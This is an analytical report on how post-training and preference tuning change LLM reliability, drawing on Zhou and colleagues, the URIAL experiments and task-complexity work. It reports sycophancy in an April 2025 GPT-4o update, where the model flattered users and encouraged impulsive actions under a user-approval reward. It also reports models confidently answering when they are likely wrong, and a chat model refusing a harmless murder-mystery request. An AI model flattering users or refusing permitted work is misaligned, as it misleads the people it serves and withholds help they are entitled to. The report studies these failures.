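Suppose a base model gets 20 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong, and avoids 50. After tuning, it gets 45 right and 50 wrong, and avoids 5. Among the questions it fails to answer correctly, the share with a wrong answer rises from 38% to 91%. Zhou and colleagues use this ratio to show that models increasingly answer when they don't know. But among the questions the model answers, the share it gets right also rises, from 40% to 47%.

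Tuning has removed a useful warning if the model used to respond to the 50 avoided questions with "I don't know", but only an accidental one if it used to produce unrelated text. According to Zhou and colleagues, the base models tended to avoid questions by producing text that nobody could interpret as an answer. Some shaped-up models said more often that they could not answer, but not consistently enough to make up for the overall fall in avoidance.

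The shaped-up models were also more stable across phrasings. The measure of stability is

$$s_c = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[P(\text{second correct} \mid \text{first correct}) + P(\text{second not correct} \mid \text{first not correct})\Big]$$

where "first" and "second" are answers to two phrasings of one question. A model that gets a random 90% of all prompts right scores (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5, the minimum. A model whose success depends only on the question, not the phrasing, scores 1. Higher accuracy therefore doesn't raise this score automatically, as it usually does with reliable@10.

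The result is therefore fairly good evidence that the released chat models were less sensitive to irrelevant wording than the base models. Part of the gain probably came from the chat models recognizing a prompt as a request, since some base models could do easy tasks only with carefully chosen prompts. The improvement was smaller in LLaMA than in GPT, and phrasing still mattered for some questions in every family.

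In this report's terms, the models' correctness and consistency improved, but they got worse at holding back when they were likely to be wrong. "Less reliable" in the paper's title refers to errors that users can't predict or catch.

In a second survey, participants, mostly non-experts, judged whether model answers were correct. They accepted wrong answers so often that Zhou and colleagues considered their checking safe only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, both of which are simple to check. The published results break these mistakes down by difficulty, not by training, so they don't show whether tuning made errors more convincing. The before-and-after experiment by Wen and colleagues is better evidence on that question.

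### What the Nature study shows about preference tuning

Only seven of the 15 shaped-up models were trained with RLHF: text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5 Turbo, two versions of GPT-4 and three Llama 2 chat models. The six BLOOMz models, the shaped-up versions of BLOOM, were trained only with SFT, on many tasks. Zhou and colleagues report that their observations about GPT and LLaMA also apply to BLOOM, so SFT can produce the same pattern without preference tuning.

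Among the base models, none of which had been tuned, wrong answers also became considerably more common as training compute increased.

The models in each BLOOM and Llama 2 pair share the same pretraining, which separates the effect of post-training from that of size. But the Llama 2 chat models went through SFT, RLHF and safety training, so the Llama 2 pairs can't show what RLHF added. In the GPT series, the closest comparison to a test of RLHF is between text-davinci-002, which OpenAI trained on demonstrations and selected model outputs, and text-davinci-003, which it trained with RLHF. Both have 175 billion parameters, but Zhou and colleagues give no figures for the data or compute used to train either, so the models may differ in other ways.

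Zhou and colleagues attribute this to developers wanting high benchmark scores and models that looked diligent, and to post-training that usually penalized hedging. Their explanation fits the argument that grading rewards guessing, but the study did not vary the reward to test it. They suggest training models on people's expectations of difficulty and on the mistakes people make when checking answers. If they are right, the problem comes from what developers reward, and the same methods could correct it.

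### Replies and newer models

The main objection was that the models were old. In comments collected by Science Media Centre Spain in *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024), Pablo Haya Coll said that the journal had received the paper in June 2023, more than a year before publishing it. He tried some of the paper's prompts on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason before answering, and found that it did significantly better where GPT-4 had failed. Andreas Kaltenbrunner added that anagrams, long additions and city distances are unusually hard for language models, and that few people use the models for such tasks.

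Zhou and colleagues replied with examples from o1-mini, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. o1-preview could unscramble "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy", which has different letters, instead of "yummy". On some of the hardest questions, the o1 models worked for over 100 seconds and then gave a wrong answer with no indication that they were stuck. These examples show that the failures still happened, but not how often, because Zhou and colleagues selected them. Haya Coll's informal check has the same weakness.

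Results suggest that newer models made few errors on simple questions, but still made some. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports error rates of 0.75% for o1 at its highest effort setting, about 2.4% for GPT-4o and 6.9% for Claude 3.5 Haiku on benchmarks cleaned of faulty questions. A rate below 1% would be good enough for many uses, but not for a task that chains hundreds of such steps without checking them.

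*Beyond accuracy* describes twelve released models that each carried out a medical assessment task three times. Several made no errors when they finished the task but failed to finish it on at least one run, a failure that a single run can miss. Dong and colleagues also found that GPT-5 fails some altered versions of requests it can handle. Stability therefore remains a separate problem from average accuracy. None of these tests includes the same model before preference tuning.

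### Getting chat behaviour from a base model with a prompt

Even a clean difference between a base model and its chat version doesn't show whether tuning taught the model something new or made it use an ability it already had. The second view is called the superficial alignment hypothesis, according to which a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use.

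Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had Llama 2 7B Chat answer 1,000 requests. At each token, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how highly it ranked the token the chat model had chosen. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. Most of the larger differences came early in the answer and involved words such as "However", "Thank" and "cannot", which organize a reply, make it polite or begin a refusal.

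Two models trained only with SFT differed from their base models about as rarely, so the result isn't specific to RLHF. Counting tokens can make a large change look small. A model's first word, "Yes" or "No", may determine whether it tells a user that 8 grams of paracetamol is safe, and the base model would probably continue either opening fluently. The comparison also ignores confidence. If tuning raises the probability of the top token from 0.5 to 0.99, the ranking stays the same, although calibration may have changed a lot.

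The second test avoids these problems by having the base model write the whole answer. Lin and colleagues gave it a prompt they call URIAL, which contains general instructions and three fixed examples of good answers, about 1,000 tokens in total. GPT-4 and ChatGPT then scored the answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, factuality and safety. The table gives the averages.

| Base model | Base model, plain template | Base model, URIAL | Developer's chat version |
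|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (RLHF) |
| Mistral 7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 (SFT) |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (RLHF) |

The bottom row is the most relevant because it shows a prompted base model slightly ahead of a model trained with RLHF. Length can't explain this, since the base model's answers averaged 171 words and the chat model's 258. In one case, Llama 2 70B Chat refused a harmless request for a twist in a murder mystery.

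But the prompted model had some help from preference tuning. Lin and colleagues modelled their examples on the structure and tone of answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4, and took their instructions from Llama 2 Chat. Chat models then judged the results. The experiment shows that a base model can copy this style from three examples, but it doesn't show that anyone would have developed the style without preference tuning.

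Preference tuning may also have affected the "base" models through their pretraining data, as it may have with Qwen2.5. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that nobody can rule out that the training data of recent base models such as Llama and Mistral includes other models' outputs.

### Where prompting falls short

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, repeated the comparison on MT-Bench, a test with a request and a follow-up, which GPT-4 scores from 1 to 10. These are five of the nine models they compared:

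| Model | First request, URIAL | First request, chat version | Follow-up, URIAL | Follow-up, chat version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

Prompting scored higher on the first request for only two of the nine models, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B v0.1, which were among those Lin and colleagues had tested. It scored lower on the follow-up for all nine. Answering a follow-up requires the model to consider the earlier exchange, so the follow-up scores are directly relevant to context sensitivity.

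Some of that gap arose because each example contained only one exchange. With two-exchange examples, Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the chat version's 7.73. The newer chat models had also had more extensive post-training, and preference tuning was only one part of it.

Zhao and colleagues found that the sampling settings mattered nearly as much as the examples. At temperature 0 with a penalty on repeated words, the base version of Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 with no examples and 7.00 with URIAL. The base model did much worse at higher temperatures, while the chat model scored about the same at every setting. Tuning made good answers less dependent on careful sampling, a practical gain in reliability even if the base model could already write them.

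Other evidence for the hypothesis depends on how much help the prompt provides. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024), prompted base models' answers resembled tuned models' answers as closely as the tuned models' answers resembled one another. However, the prompts included hints about what the answer should contain. For the child asking about paracetamol, such a hint might mention checking whether somebody has swallowed any tablets, and the prompt would then supply much of what makes the answer suit the child.

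Style and correctness may not be separable, because a change that looks superficial can improve accuracy. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) describes adding only the stylistic part of tuning to a base model. In one example, the model then began its answer with "To find", worked in steps and reached a more reasonable answer than it had without the change.

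Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, argue more directly against that hypothesis. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on increasing numbers of examples, and performance followed a power law, so each doubling of the examples improved it by a similar factor. The models also became better at using new knowledge to answer questions that required several steps. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification. Their evidence concerns fine-tuning on examples, so it doesn't show what preference tuning adds.

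### Making an ability easier to reach

Part of this dispute comes from the vague word "superficial". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace it with a quantity. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with parameters $\theta$, they define

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

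$P$ is a program that may use the model, and its length includes any prompt, training data or new parameters it contains. A small value means the model needs little added information to reach the score. Nobody can compute the exact minimum, so the researchers tried many prompts and forms of fine-tuning and recorded the shortest programs they found.

On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the score of the base version of Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. The 7-billion-parameter base model scored 67.6% at best, which required about 625 kilobytes. After post-training, information beyond about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference to the 7-billion-parameter model's score. Post-training thus greatly reduced the information needed to get strong performance that pretraining had already made possible.

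Post-training also raised the best score, in SmolLM3's case from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K. Some of that improvement may come from practice on the same kind of problem, because the post-training data included the training material for this test.

An ability that takes the right 600 kilobytes to bring out is of little use to someone who just types a question. Tuning could therefore make a model more dependable in practice even if it taught the model nothing new. But Vergara-Browne and colleagues compared base models with fully post-trained ones, so SFT or RLVR, rather than preference tuning, may account for most of the difference.

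### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of a released model involves an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt to limit the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

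In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave more detail on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The model update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

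Under the formula for the RLHF optimum, a modest change in weights could do this. Suppose a flattering answer lowers the main reward by 1 point and raises the thumbs signal by 0.6, and the total reward is a weighted average of the two. With 45% of the weight on the main reward, flattery lowers the total by 0.12 points. With 30%, it raises the total by 0.12. At $\beta = 0.1$, the 45% weighting cuts the odds of flattery to about a third of their starting value, while the 30% weighting more than triples them. OpenAI has not published the real weights.

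OpenAI's offline tests covered areas such as mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI's explanation was that some of them were more concerned about the change in tone and style. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI released the update because of the user trial's positive results and later called that decision wrong.

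The user trial was a poor check on the new reward because both relied on users' approval. The trial's measures included thumbs ratings, the same kind of signal that training had just begun to reward.

### What one incident can establish

The incident shows that a developer can train on user approval, see good results in standard tests and a user trial, and still release a model that is plainly too agreeable. A single case can't show how often such training has this effect.

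The GPT-4o failure does not show that preference tuning in general caused the sycophancy. The restored version had also gone through reinforcement learning with several reward signals, so the comparison is between two post-trained models. OpenAI described the restored version's behaviour as more balanced. If OpenAI's assessment is right, one reward restrained sycophancy and another probably increased it. Open models tested at each training stage show a similar dependence on the data.

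OpenAI also changed several things at once, and it stated its explanation cautiously. It saw evidence that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but no evidence that it did so broadly. To show the effect of the thumbs signal alone, OpenAI would have to retrain the model without it, keep everything else the same and publish sycophancy scores for both models.

### What developers test before a release

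After the rollback, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to stop a launch, even when user trials look good. Until then, the safety tests that could block a release had mostly covered harm by malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide and health. OpenAI had used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.

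OpenAI publishes system cards that describe its safety testing for major launches. Readers can compare sycophancy, hallucination or refusal scores from one release to the next if the test stays the same. They can't isolate the effect of preference tuning unless the developer also reports the score of the checkpoint just before that stage. Some basic measures of reliability are missing even for finished models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the reports on nine recent model families.

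It may no longer be possible to isolate a preference stage in current commercial models. OpenAI described a single process of reinforcement learning in which the rewards reflect whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the company's written rules and liked by users. Comparing checkpoints from before and after that process would measure the combined effect of all these rewards. Measuring the effect of preferences alone would require a second training run without the preference-based rewards.
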